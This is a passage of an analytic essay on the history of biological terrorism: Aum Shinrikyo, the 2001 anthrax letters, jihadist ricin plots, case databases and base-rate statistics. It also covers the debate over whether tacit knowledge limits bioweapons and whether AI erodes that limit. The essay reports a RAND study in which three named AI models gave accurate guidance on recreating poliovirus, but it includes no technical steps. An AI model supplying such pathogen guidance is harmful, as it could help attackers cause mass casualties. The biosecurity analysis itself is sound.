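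The interviews are limited evidence because they took place well over a decade after the events, and a prisoner may prefer to remember an ambitious plan rather than an embarrassing mistake. There is some physical evidence to check them against. Scientists analysed the samples that police had collected in 1993 and found that the bacteria closely matched a strain held at Endo's old university. This makes it more likely that a contact there supplied the bacteria, but it does not show what the group intended to do with them.

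The case also suggests that biological weapons demand more hands-on skill than chemical ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that biological work requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's record is consistent with this, since the sect made working sarin but failed to make a working biological weapon under the same leadership and with the same funds. But its chemists may simply have been better than its biologists. Asahara himself came to believe that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

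### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax to news organisations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, including postal workers who had only handled the mail. Cleaning the contaminated buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The letters arrived within weeks of al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September and contained phrases such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Bergen argues that they strongly influenced President George W. Bush and his advisers, who took them as a sign that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction. The investigators eventually reached a very different conclusion.

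Investigators first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher whom Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how investigators eliminated him as a suspect. They later turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick and had helped the FBI analyse the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, shortly before prosecutors were due to charge him.

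In February 2010, *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* stated that Ivins "acted alone in planning and executing these attacks". No court tested this claim, and the case against him was circumstantial. Investigators traced the anthrax to a flask of spores that he had created and maintained. He had worked unusually late in his laboratory in the weeks before the letters were posted and could not explain why to the FBI's satisfaction. Investigators also accused him of submitting a false sample to mislead them. They suggested that his motive was to create a public scare that would rescue a vaccine programme to which he had devoted much of his career.

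The scientific link to the flask was the most impressive part of the case and became the most disputed. The spores in the letters included a few unusual genetic variants. The FBI collected more than a thousand samples from laboratories and searched them for the same variants. The few that contained all of them appeared to derive from Ivins's flask. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) quotes the official summary's statement that investigators had "conclusively determined" the source by 2007.

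A committee of the National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and disagreed. In February 2011 it found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The same variants might have arisen independently in another batch. The committee also saw serious limits to calculating a statistical probability for the strength of the match, because the collected samples were not a random selection of the world's anthrax. It thought the evidence that Ivins had submitted a false sample was weaker than the Justice Department had said.

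The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty and had no mandate to assess the rest of the investigation. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone. This is reasonable, but it makes the case depend more on the late nights, the motive and Ivins's troubled mental state, all of which might also be true of an innocent man. More than a hundred other people had access to the flask or to material from it, and outsiders have to trust the FBI's account of how it excluded them. Ivins was probably the sender, but assessments that present his guilt as proven go too far.

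### Why an insider is different

If Ivins was guilty, he had none of the problems that defeated Aum. He had decades of training, legal access to dangerous material, proper equipment and a good excuse for being in the laboratory. He would have acted alone, without recruits who might talk, but a government had spent years providing almost everything he needed.

The letters are therefore poor evidence of what a novice could do, with or without AI, but much better evidence about people who already work with pathogens. The main obstacle for such a person is deciding to attack, and the main safeguards are screening and supervision. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists that reviewed Ivins's medical records concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance.

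This conclusion does not depend entirely on Ivins being guilty. Most people who doubt the case against him look for another trained scientist with access to a laboratory. In one smaller insider case, in 1996, Diane Thompson, who worked in a hospital laboratory in Dallas, infected twelve colleagues with bacteria that matched the laboratory's own stock. All survived.

The sender's expertise did not make the anthrax letters especially deadly. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the letters killed. The comparison helps to explain why most terrorists use guns, bombs and vehicles. It is less useful for judging how many people the sender could have killed, because the first letters told readers to take penicillin, so the sender may have wanted to cause fear more than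 death.

### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after Aum's attacks that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. After September 2001, they expected the attacker to be al-Qaeda.

Al-Qaeda had a small biological programme. Files on a computer that a journalist bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell show that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, took up the idea in 1999 with a starting budget of a few thousand dollars. He wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make, whereas Asahara had decided that similar American warnings were a trick.

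Zawahiri first relied on a Pakistani government microbiologist, who attended scientific conferences in Europe but seems to have delivered little. In 2001 Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree in biology, spent several months setting up a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion that autumn ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested him when he came home in December. There is no good public evidence that the group ever had a usable weapon.

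The presidential commission that in 2005 criticised American intelligence agencies for overestimating Iraq's weapons also found that they had underestimated al-Qaeda's biological programme in the same period. Material captured in Afghanistan showed that the programme was further advanced than analysts had believed before the war there, although it still amounted to a laboratory and a few trained people.

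Al-Qaeda's leaders claimed much more than this in public. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that the group had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". Bergen considers a similar boast about nuclear material almost certainly false. In 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a Saudi cleric, issued a religious ruling permitting the use of such weapons against large numbers of American civilians. Such statements are evidence of interest and of a wish to frighten people, but they provide almost no evidence of capability.

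The Islamic State had far greater resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, whom it could tax at will. It put most of its effort into chemical weapons, using crude chlorine devices dozens of times and making low-grade mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, had used chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who worked against that network told Bergen that the victims all died from the blasts, not the chlorine.

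There is less evidence on biological weapons. In 2014 Syrian rebels captured a laptop from an Islamic State member, a Tunisian who had studied chemistry and physics, and found a document on biological weapons among thousands of files. A United Nations team investigating Islamic State's crimes in Iraq later reported evidence that the group had worked with toxins, including ricin, and had tested poisons on prisoners. No known attack by the group caused a disease outbreak. Bergen concludes that if an organisation with its own territory could not build an effective programme, the barriers must have been high. That may be so, but the group may also not have tried very hard, since it was at war, under constant air attack, and had cheaper ways to kill people.

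### Ricin plots from London to Gujarat

Most of the other jihadist plots that assessments cite involve ricin. Its most famous victim was Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian defector who died in London in 1978 after an attack almost certainly by the KGB or an allied service. Bergen describes terrorists' ricin weapons as "almost invariably duds".

Early reports of such plots are often wrong. In January 2003 British police raided a flat in Wood Green, north London, where Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian with links to al-Qaeda, had collected instructions and ingredients for poisons. An early test suggested ricin, and the government announced the discovery. The next month Colin Powell mentioned a British poison cell in his Security Council speech on Iraq. More careful tests at Porton Down had found no ricin in the flat, but the public did not learn this until Bourgass's trial ended in 2005. The jury convicted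 him of a conspiracy involving poisons and acquitted his four co-defendants. Bourgass had already received a life sentence for killing a police officer during his arrest. A list of cases compiled in 2003 would have wrongly recorded a ricin laboratory and a large cell.

In June 2018, German police in Cologne arrested a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State, publicly identified as Sief Allah H., after a foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases. Despite having no scientific training, he had produced a small amount of ricin in his flat and was also working on explosives. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison, and it later sentenced his wife to eight. The conviction makes this the best-documented jihadist toxin plot, but it does not establish that he could have killed a crowd with the ricin, because the police stopped him before he could try.

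A more recent case, in the Indian state of Gujarat, has not reached that stage. On 8 November 2025 the state's anti-terrorism police stopped a car at a toll plaza and arrested Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, a doctor from Hyderabad who had trained in China. They found illegal weapons in the car, and his phone records led them to two other men. The police linked him to a handler in Pakistan who belonged to the Islamic State's Khorasan branch, according to the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict's *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India* (2025).

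India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in a special court in Ahmedabad that May. According to The South First's *NIA files charges against three, including Hyderabad doctor, over bioterrorism conspiracy* (2026), the agency accuses Mohiuddin of turning his home into a secret laboratory for preparing ricin, which the three men allegedly meant to use to poison people in public places. His handler had allegedly promised to make him the Islamic State's leader in South Asia. The other two men, Azad and Mohammad Suhel, allegedly collected money and weapons from a hiding place in Rajasthan and carried out reconnaissance. The agency did not say that Mohiuddin had made any ricin. There is no public report of a verdict, so these remain allegations.

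Descriptions of what police found in the car have changed. Early reports mentioned nearly four kilograms of castor-bean mash, and Bergen repeated this in September 2026. According to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), the charges refer to a bottle containing four litres of castor oil. Castor oil is an ordinary product anyone may own, so it would be weaker evidence for the accusation than mash. The court will have the laboratory reports, but until they become public, the case should not count as evidence of what the Islamic State can make.

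### The cases nobody knows about

Case reports can only describe attempts that somebody discovered, and several of these discoveries depended on luck. If the group's leaders had not split, the medical literature might still attribute the Oregon poisoning to poor restaurant hygiene. Aum released its biological products repeatedly from 1990 onwards, but the police understood what had happened only after the sect used sarin. In July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls with a knife in Southport, England. Police then searched his home and found ricin, which he later pleaded guilty to producing. If he had not committed the murders, or had thrown the ricin away first, there would probably be no record of it.

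These gaps are systematic, because failed attempts that make nobody ill go unnoticed, whereas a large outbreak of a rare disease will attract doctors and police, though they may not recognise it as an attack. The known cases may therefore leave out many failures, as well as a few small successes that doctors mistook for natural illness.

Abandoned plans are even harder to find. A person who reads about a toxin for a month and loses interest may leave only a search history. A group that discusses a biological attack but chooses bombs instead may leave no trace, yet its reasons for rejecting biological weapons would be some of the most useful evidence. Al-Qaeda's early discussions are known because a computer containing records of them survived and a journalist happened to buy it.

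Governments also keep some cases secret. The 2005 commission's public report identified one of al-Qaeda's biological agents only as "Agent X". An intelligence service that stops a plot may say nothing to protect an informant. But a police force or a minister may have reason to announce a weak case as a major success, as happened after Wood Green. Public accounts can therefore omit serious plots and exaggerate minor ones, and outsiders have no good way to tell how far these errors cancel out.

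The standard survey of the subject, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001), compiles every case since 1900 that Carus could find in open sources of someone using, acquiring or threatening to use a biological agent. It gave analysts a better factual basis for debate, but Carus described bioterrorism as poorly understood and the survey's inventory as "clearly incomplete".

New evidence about old cases sometimes appears, as it did in the prison interviews with Aum's members. But Japan hanged Asahara, Endo and eleven other members in July 2018, so researchers can no longer ask them what they knew about their anthrax or why they kept using it.

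## Counting programmes and attacks

Case reports show how a particular sect or laboratory worked, but estimating the probability of an attack requires a count of cases. W. Seth Carus, an American analyst at the National Defense University, did much of the counting. He compiled one list of suspected state programmes and another of crimes, plots and hoaxes. Other researchers have since built large databases of terrorist events. Their totals for biological cases range from 33 to 180, mainly because they count different things.

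### The 44 suspected states

*A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (Carus, 2017) examines lists published by other experts, and the sources behind them, to determine which states actually had a programme. Of the 44 countries suspected at some point since 1915, Carus concluded that 18 never had a programme and three considered one but did not go ahead. The remaining 23 include some that only possibly had a programme, but Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the NTI collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* describes them as countries that had or likely had one.

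Most of the 23 programmes were small and crude, and many were short-lived. Rhodesia's apparently depended on one scientist and perhaps a technician, while the Soviet network employed thousands. Carus found no active programme in 1920 and possibly as many as eight in 1990. He judged that only the Soviet Union and the United States could ever have killed on the scale of nuclear weapons.

Other totals are lower, probably because their compilers left out doubtful cases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says at least 12 countries have had programmes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists 11 in a table that draws on two academic histories.

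By Carus's count, 21 of the 44 suspected countries had no programme, so an analyst who treated every suspicion as a programme would nearly double the total. For years, foreign governments and analysts suspected Libya of developing biological weapons. After Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its chemical and nuclear programmes, British and American inspectors found that it had no biological one. In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) treats an earlier academic dataset, by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, as a case study in threat inflation. Carus shares much of this scepticism but disagrees with Poor Toulabi about the status of some programmes.

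A doubtful entry can survive because each new list cites older ones. Five lists that repeat one official's remark look like five separate confirmations to a reader who doesn't check the footnotes.

This roughly even split does not give the odds that any particular accusation is false. The 44 include countries such as Britain and the United States, whose programmes are confirmed by their own archives, so suspicions without that kind of evidence were confirmed less often than the overall figure suggests. The 44 also mix careful findings with weak ones, which makes the fraction a poor guide to the four countries that the US State Department accuses today. The count also leaves out any state that hid its programme well enough never to be suspected.

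### Hoaxes, plots and attacks

Carus's survey of non-state cases from 1900 to 2000 classes a case as terrorism if the motive was political, religious or otherwise ideological, and as a crime if the motive was something like money or revenge. Carus could confirm 180 of the 249 allegations overall, and 27 of the 54 involving terrorists. About half of the allegations against states also could not be confirmed.

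| What happened | Terrorists | Criminals | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Threats and hoaxes make up 76 per cent of the confirmed cases, and another 6 per cent involved only an interest in biological agents. Perpetrators obtained an agent in only 33 cases, or 18 per cent.

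The five terrorist cases of use differ widely. They involve the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo, Kenya's Mau Mau movement, the Polish resistance in the Second World War, and a group called Dark Harvest. The British accused the Mau Mau of poisoning livestock. Dark Harvest left contaminated soil, apparently from Gruinard, at Porton Down as a protest. A Polish official claimed that the resistance had killed 200 Germans with biological agents, but nobody has confirmed this. Carus found verified human illness in only one of the five cases, the Rajneeshees' poisoning in Oregon.

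Carus wrote of an "explosion of interest" among criminals in the 1990s, and 153 of the 180 cases date from that decade. But in 94 of those 153, the perpetrators were not clearly criminals or terrorists, and nearly all of the 94 were anthrax hoaxes. The trend also depends on how hard people look for cases. At an earlier stage of the research, only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s, compared with 19 of 27 in the 2001 edition.

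START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains the *Global Terrorism Database*, which records more than 200,000 terrorist events of every kind since 1970. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* found that 38 of the events up to 2019 involved biological weapons, or about one in 5,000. Another search of the database for the same years found 33 biological attacks, which killed nine people and injured 806.

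START also built the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases. It includes failed attempts and plots as well as attacks, but only those with an ideological motive. According to START, earlier compilers had made little effort to check whether an event had really happened and had mostly treated all sources as equally reliable. The 2017 version of POICN contained 107 biological incidents.

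Its successor had grown to 593 events by 2024, about 132 of them biological (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). Only 28 of the biological events were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has involved a toxin. The database also records 32 cases, covering all four kinds of weapon, in which plotters abandoned their plan. At least 12 of those cases led to a plot with conventional weapons instead.

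The same database records 546 deaths, but that figure covers every kind of weapon, and most of the attacks were chemical, so quoting it for bioterrorism would be badly misleading. The database also leaves out purely criminal cases, which START has begun to collect separately. For this reason, it omits four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the American president since 2012.

### From a count to a yearly rate

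The simplest way to get a base rate is to divide the number of events by the number of years. For bioterrorism and biocrime, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. Most of these incidents hurt few people or nobody. The method doesn't work for large attacks because there are none to count.

No biological attack is known to have killed 1,000 people since the Second World War ended about 80 years ago. Few people would conclude from this observed rate of zero that such an attack is impossible. It is more useful to ask how high the true rate could be before 80 years without one became surprising.

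If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent every year, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent, so a record with no attacks would be quite ordinary. The chance of such a record would fall to about 20 per cent if the annual risk were 2 per cent, and to less than 1 in 4,000 if it were 10 per cent.

By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would produce such an empty record less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is the yearly chance *p* at which 80 empty years have exactly a 5 per cent probability:

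(1 − *p*)^80 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 per cent a year

Dividing three by the number of years gives almost the same answer, since 3/80 is 3.75 per cent. The shortcut works for any long run of years without an event.

The annual rate of 3.7 per cent is an upper bound, and a rate of zero fits the record even better. But at 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such attack in the next decade would be about 31 per cent. Eighty years without one are therefore compatible with a danger that most governments would take very seriously.

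A single event leaves a wide range of plausible attack rates. If a 50-year record contains one attack, the obvious estimate is 2 per cent a year, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 per cent to about 11 per cent, or from one attack in 2,000 years to one every nine. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of at least one attack in 50 years, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of no more than one.

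The anthrax letters come close to this example. They were the only lethal case among 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 in a list that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use.

Choices about the period covered and the weight given to wartime cases can change these results. An 80-year window that opens just after Japan's defeat leaves out the largest known use of biological weapons, and starting a few years earlier would include the Zhejiang campaign of 1942. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 uses or possible uses by states in 85 years, which suggests a yearly chance of about 20 per cent, and then halved that figure because many of the cases came from rare wars between great powers. Some reduction is reasonable, but the data do not show that it should be a half.

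Analysts can also calculate rates per attempt instead of per year. In Carus's survey, five terrorist groups used an agent, and none is confirmed to have killed anyone. But with only five groups, there would be a one in 20 chance of seeing no deaths even if each group had a 45 per cent chance of killing someone.

### What the averages hide

These calculations assume that the record is complete. Binder's team used only public material, and with each update it searched earlier years again for cases it had missed. The count for each country also depends on how much information is public. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events, perhaps partly because its courts publish so much. China has 24 events, but 22 of them come from government reports about one group in 1998.

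Missing cases affect a risk estimate in different ways. Counting an overlooked attempt that hurt nobody raises the estimated number of attempts but lowers their estimated success rate, so the expected harm stays the same. Counting an attack that doctors mistook for a natural outbreak raises the expected harm. Overlooked failures still matter when estimating the effect of better tools, because they might have succeeded with more help.

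A worse problem is that a few events cause most of the casualties. In the search that found 806 injuries, the Oregon poisoning would account for about 93 per cent of the injuries, and the anthrax letters for five of the nine deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe this pattern with a power law, a rule under which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by a fixed factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they use a factor of about three. An attack that kills 100 people is then about a third as likely as one that kills ten, but ten times as deadly, so it adds about three times as much to expected deaths. An attack that kills 1,000 adds about three times as much as that.

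If the rule holds, most of the expected deaths come from attacks larger than any that has happened, and the total depends on the largest attack the analyst includes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the rule to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack of some size every year and guessed that a tenth of the attacks this deadly would end in human extinction, which gave a yearly extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million.

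That extends the pattern a very long way. The two authors' example from the upper end of the record is Aum's sarin attack, which used a chemical weapon and injured far more people than it killed. A rule that fits poisonings and nerve gas may not fit an epidemic, which grows by a different process. They call the extrapolation "naive" and accept that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Their more modest point, that a policy based only on typical attacks will miss most of the possible harm, is easier to defend.

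The calculations also assume a constant rate, but the rate has varied. Binder finds that ideologically motivated events across all four kinds of weapon rose rapidly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. Surges in attacks often came from single organisations, such as Aum in the early 1990s and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. One new group could therefore change the rate for several years.

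Technology could change the rate of attacks for longer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that models built on historical data "fail to account for the primary source of future risk", meaning developments that put advanced weapons within reach of many more people. If the tools available to attackers changed fundamentally three years ago, only the years since are direct evidence about the new rate. Three years without an attack would rule out little more than a rate above one a year. The older record is still useful as evidence of how many people want to kill in this way, which probably changes more slowly than the tools do.

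### Forecasts with a deadline

People who expected the danger to rise soon have often given a date. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg, 2009) quotes a 1961 magazine article which predicted that, barring a miracle, nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States "not later than 1980". In 1995 William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, said that terrorists would use biological warfare and that only the time and place were uncertain. American officials reportedly told a closed Senate hearing in April 1998 that an attack was highly likely within ten years.

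The best-known forecast with a deadline appeared in *World at Risk* (2008), the report of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress set up and former senator Bob Graham chaired. The commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". It focused on nuclear and biological weapons and thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological one. It presented the forecast as its belief, after six months of work and more than 250 interviews.

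By the end of 2013, terrorists had neither exploded a nuclear weapon nor caused mass deaths with a biological one. The commission's forecast of an even chance over five years was bold even when it was made, since it implied a rate of about 13 per cent a year. The 63 years up to 2008 without a biological attack that killed 1,000 people gave an upper bound of just under 5 per cent a year for such an attack. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the commission included nuclear weapons and set no minimum number of deaths. Even so, it must have believed that the danger had risen well above anything in the record.

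Five years without an attack is only modest evidence against a forecast like this. Someone who in 2008 gave equal weight to the commission, which put the chance of an attack in that period at 50 per cent, and to a sceptic who put it at 5 per cent, should afterwards have given the commission's view a weight of about 34 per cent. The forecast is even harder to judge because it applied only if governments failed to act, and its defenders can say that governments did act and so prevented the attack.

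Repeated missed forecasts are stronger evidence than a single miss, and together they suggest that specialists have tended to overestimate how soon attackers would succeed. The forecasts are not fully independent, though, because the forecasters were reasoning from the same few cases. Officials also have an incentive to warn too often, because missing a real attack hurts them much more than warning of one that never comes. Even Carus, who had found one harmful terrorist attack in a century, wrote in 2001 that some group seemed increasingly likely to become capable of causing massive casualties. No group has shown that capability in the 25 years since.

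Some warnings of a biological attack were roughly right about the timing but mostly wrong about the attacker and the scale. The anthrax letters arrived within four years of the 1998 Senate hearing, and a book from the National Academies says they bore out the predictions "sooner than most had expected". But the letters killed five people and probably came from an American government scientist.

These failures do not set an upper limit on the risk once attackers have better tools. Peter Bergen's history of exaggerated warnings in CTC Sentinel ends by quoting the economist Thomas Schelling on the "tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". That is a fair warning to sceptics, but the forecasters who were wrong in 1961 and 2008 could have used it to defend their predictions too. A new forecast deserves more trust than theirs if the forecaster can identify what stopped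 earlier attackers and show that the obstacle has weakened.

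## Why most efforts fell short, and whether AI changes that

Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and access to published science, and the Soviet Union and Iraq had far more of all three. Their biological weapons still disappointed the people who ordered them. The leading explanation is that the work depends on skills that are hard to write down, and on organisations stable enough to keep people with those skills working together. If so, an AI system that supplies text removes only part of the difficulty. Critics reply that a good adviser can put most of those skills into words, and that language models already do. Motive also matters, because a group's failure is poor evidence of the task's difficulty if the group never tried very hard.

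### Skills that are hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how it organises its work, who manages it and whether its people can learn from one another. She thinks analysts missed this because they borrowed their method from the assessment of nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that governments can watch. Biological materials and equipment are dual use and widely sold, so analysts found no similar obstacle and concluded that the weapons were easy to make.

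She expanded the article into a book in 2014, which four scholars reviewed in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016). The book follows the sociologist Harry Collins in dividing tacit knowledge into two kinds. Experts could put the first kind into words, but usually only after someone has worked beside them and noticed what they do. The second kind is too unconscious or too complex to describe, and people acquire it through long collaboration.

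In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells a story from laser physics that involves both kinds of knowledge. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. A Soviet scientist later visited a British laboratory and revealed that his team greased a thread in the apparatus with oil from their own skin instead of animal fat. Anyone can write that down in a sentence, but the British still needed about a year of practice to match the results.

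Biological work is also difficult because living things vary. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory mastering a single technique and then could not repeat it at home. Weapons work took longer to learn. Leading virologists recruited in the 1970s by Vector, the Soviet virus institute, needed about five years, even with teachers from an older weapons institute. Veterans of the American weapons program, who had started without such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley they had needed about two decades.

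These are recollections, and people with a rare skill may like to stress how rare it is. But when she asked a Russian veteran about terrorists and anthrax, he first said that making a weapon would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and he listed so many specialists it would need that he changed his mind. She says American veterans did the same.

Published papers leave out much of this work. One controversial bird flu study took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but filled only eight pages in *Science*, according to Eden and colleagues' roundtable. An article from the Belfer Center says the American advisory board that first opposed publication could not assess the tacit knowledge behind the study. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that important details emerged only when the World Health Organization brought flu researchers together, and that the board then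 reversed its advice.

Kathleen Vogel, her frequent collaborator, applied the argument to intelligence agencies. In a 2013 talk, according to Patel, Vogel complained that analysts study written knowledge and forget the tacit kind. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, as New Books Network describes it, contrasts a "biotech revolution" view, in which the threat spreads with the technology, with a "biosocial" view that also examines the people and institutions using it. Vogel has since criticised work on AI and biological threats for concentrating on the technology itself.

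Skills also fade when people retire or a team breaks up. When the American government tried to remake a material for its Trident nuclear warheads in the early 2000s, it ran into delays and rising costs because many of the specialists had left. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), Vogel called for ways to measure how quickly former Soviet weapons scientists were losing their skills. Nobody seems to have produced a reliable measure.

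In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) agree that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts assessments of the threat, but they also find that information and communications technology has partly eroded the barrier it poses. That barrier was therefore weakening years before the public had chatbots, and even scholars who take it seriously should not treat it as fixed.

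### Testing the theory on five programmes

The Soviet Union is the best test because it had nearly everything else. Its Stepnogorsk plant received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed an anthrax weapon, yet took five years to produce the weapon and needed members of the original team on site. Secrecy made such problems worse, because a scientist who was stuck often did not know which colleague elsewhere had the answer and could not have asked. The KGB and the Communist Party interfered, and staff sometimes falsified results. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one despite a 20-year head start. She adds that the vast expansion after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972 never produced a weapon based on a genetically engineered agent.

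Scientists in the American programme had more freedom, but its leaders reorganised it repeatedly and gave it low priority. It also had no one like General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime atomic bomb project and kept politicians informed and willing to fund it.

In the smaller programmes, the need for secrecy led leaders to choose staff for loyalty over competence. Iraq began with some capable scientists but replaced many of them with members of the ruling party. Other scientists in its programme were experts in the wrong subject, such as cancer. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the facilities because the programme's director trusted him. Aum Shinrikyo moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security and lost some of what its members had learned. Rosenau similarly explains Aum's failure by arguing that a paranoid sect is a poor place for scientific judgement.

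Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear programmes, thinks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never says clearly what counts as success. She replies that she means a weapon that "when delivered can produce mass casualty effects", which only the United States and the Soviet Union achieved. By that definition, Iraq failed even though it filled bombs and warheads. South Africa failed too, although Hymans points out that its programme supplied the country's death squads with the assassination weapons they wanted. Her definition suits an inquiry into catastrophic attacks, but the failures it counts are no reassurance about poisonings.

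Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was managed as badly as she describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists room to hide from Moscow, whereas Iraq's scientists had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. She answers that Soviet scientists were far from free, and credits the programme's achievements to a few directors and political patrons who got around the system. She notes that South Africa's programme had complete freedom from political control, and that its director used this freedom to enrich himself.

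Her answer is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. She applies eight factors, three inside a programme and five outside it, to five cases. Some combination of eight factors will fit almost any outcome. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wanted a table comparing every case on every factor, and she declined because the interactions were too complex. He also doubts that the Soviet record proves much about genetic engineering, since a programme with so many problems would have struggled with any technology.

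The five cases support the narrower conclusion that money, published science and equipment were not enough, and that secrecy repeatedly damaged the work. They are much weaker evidence about how far a small, competent group could get, because none of them involved such a group.

### The case that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the fullest case against this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They argue that AI companies' safety assessments underestimate the danger because they rely on poor tests and assume that weapons work needs tacit knowledge. They think this may create a false sense of security.

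According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that outlines the paper, the paper defines tacit knowledge as whatever a project needs that people cannot easily articulate. Knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. The paper then breaks the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as obtaining what a project needs, choosing between options and working out why something failed. It assesses whether a written or spoken adviser could help with each ability, and concludes that one usually could.

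Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no scientific training, but he taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and carried the project from the first idea to the attack. He kept notes that were part diary and part manual. The notes show that he made choices no instructions covered and recovered from repeated problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was much more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also review earlier efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work.

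Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recreating live poliovirus, which they regard as representative of work on other viruses. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that such systems could already guide a motivated user. They want new tests built around the abilities that make a project succeed, but doubt that tests alone will be enough. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they conceded that it might already be too late for better tests to help, and complained that existing tests overlook the help that models give to people who are already skilled.

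Other research lends the general idea some support. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can study experts' decisions, infer the unstated knowledge behind them and explain it to novices. In Collins's terms, this is knowledge that experts could have put into words but had not. The method needs a record of what the experts did, which exists for their decisions but mostly not for the feel of handling living cells.

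### Where the two sides disagree

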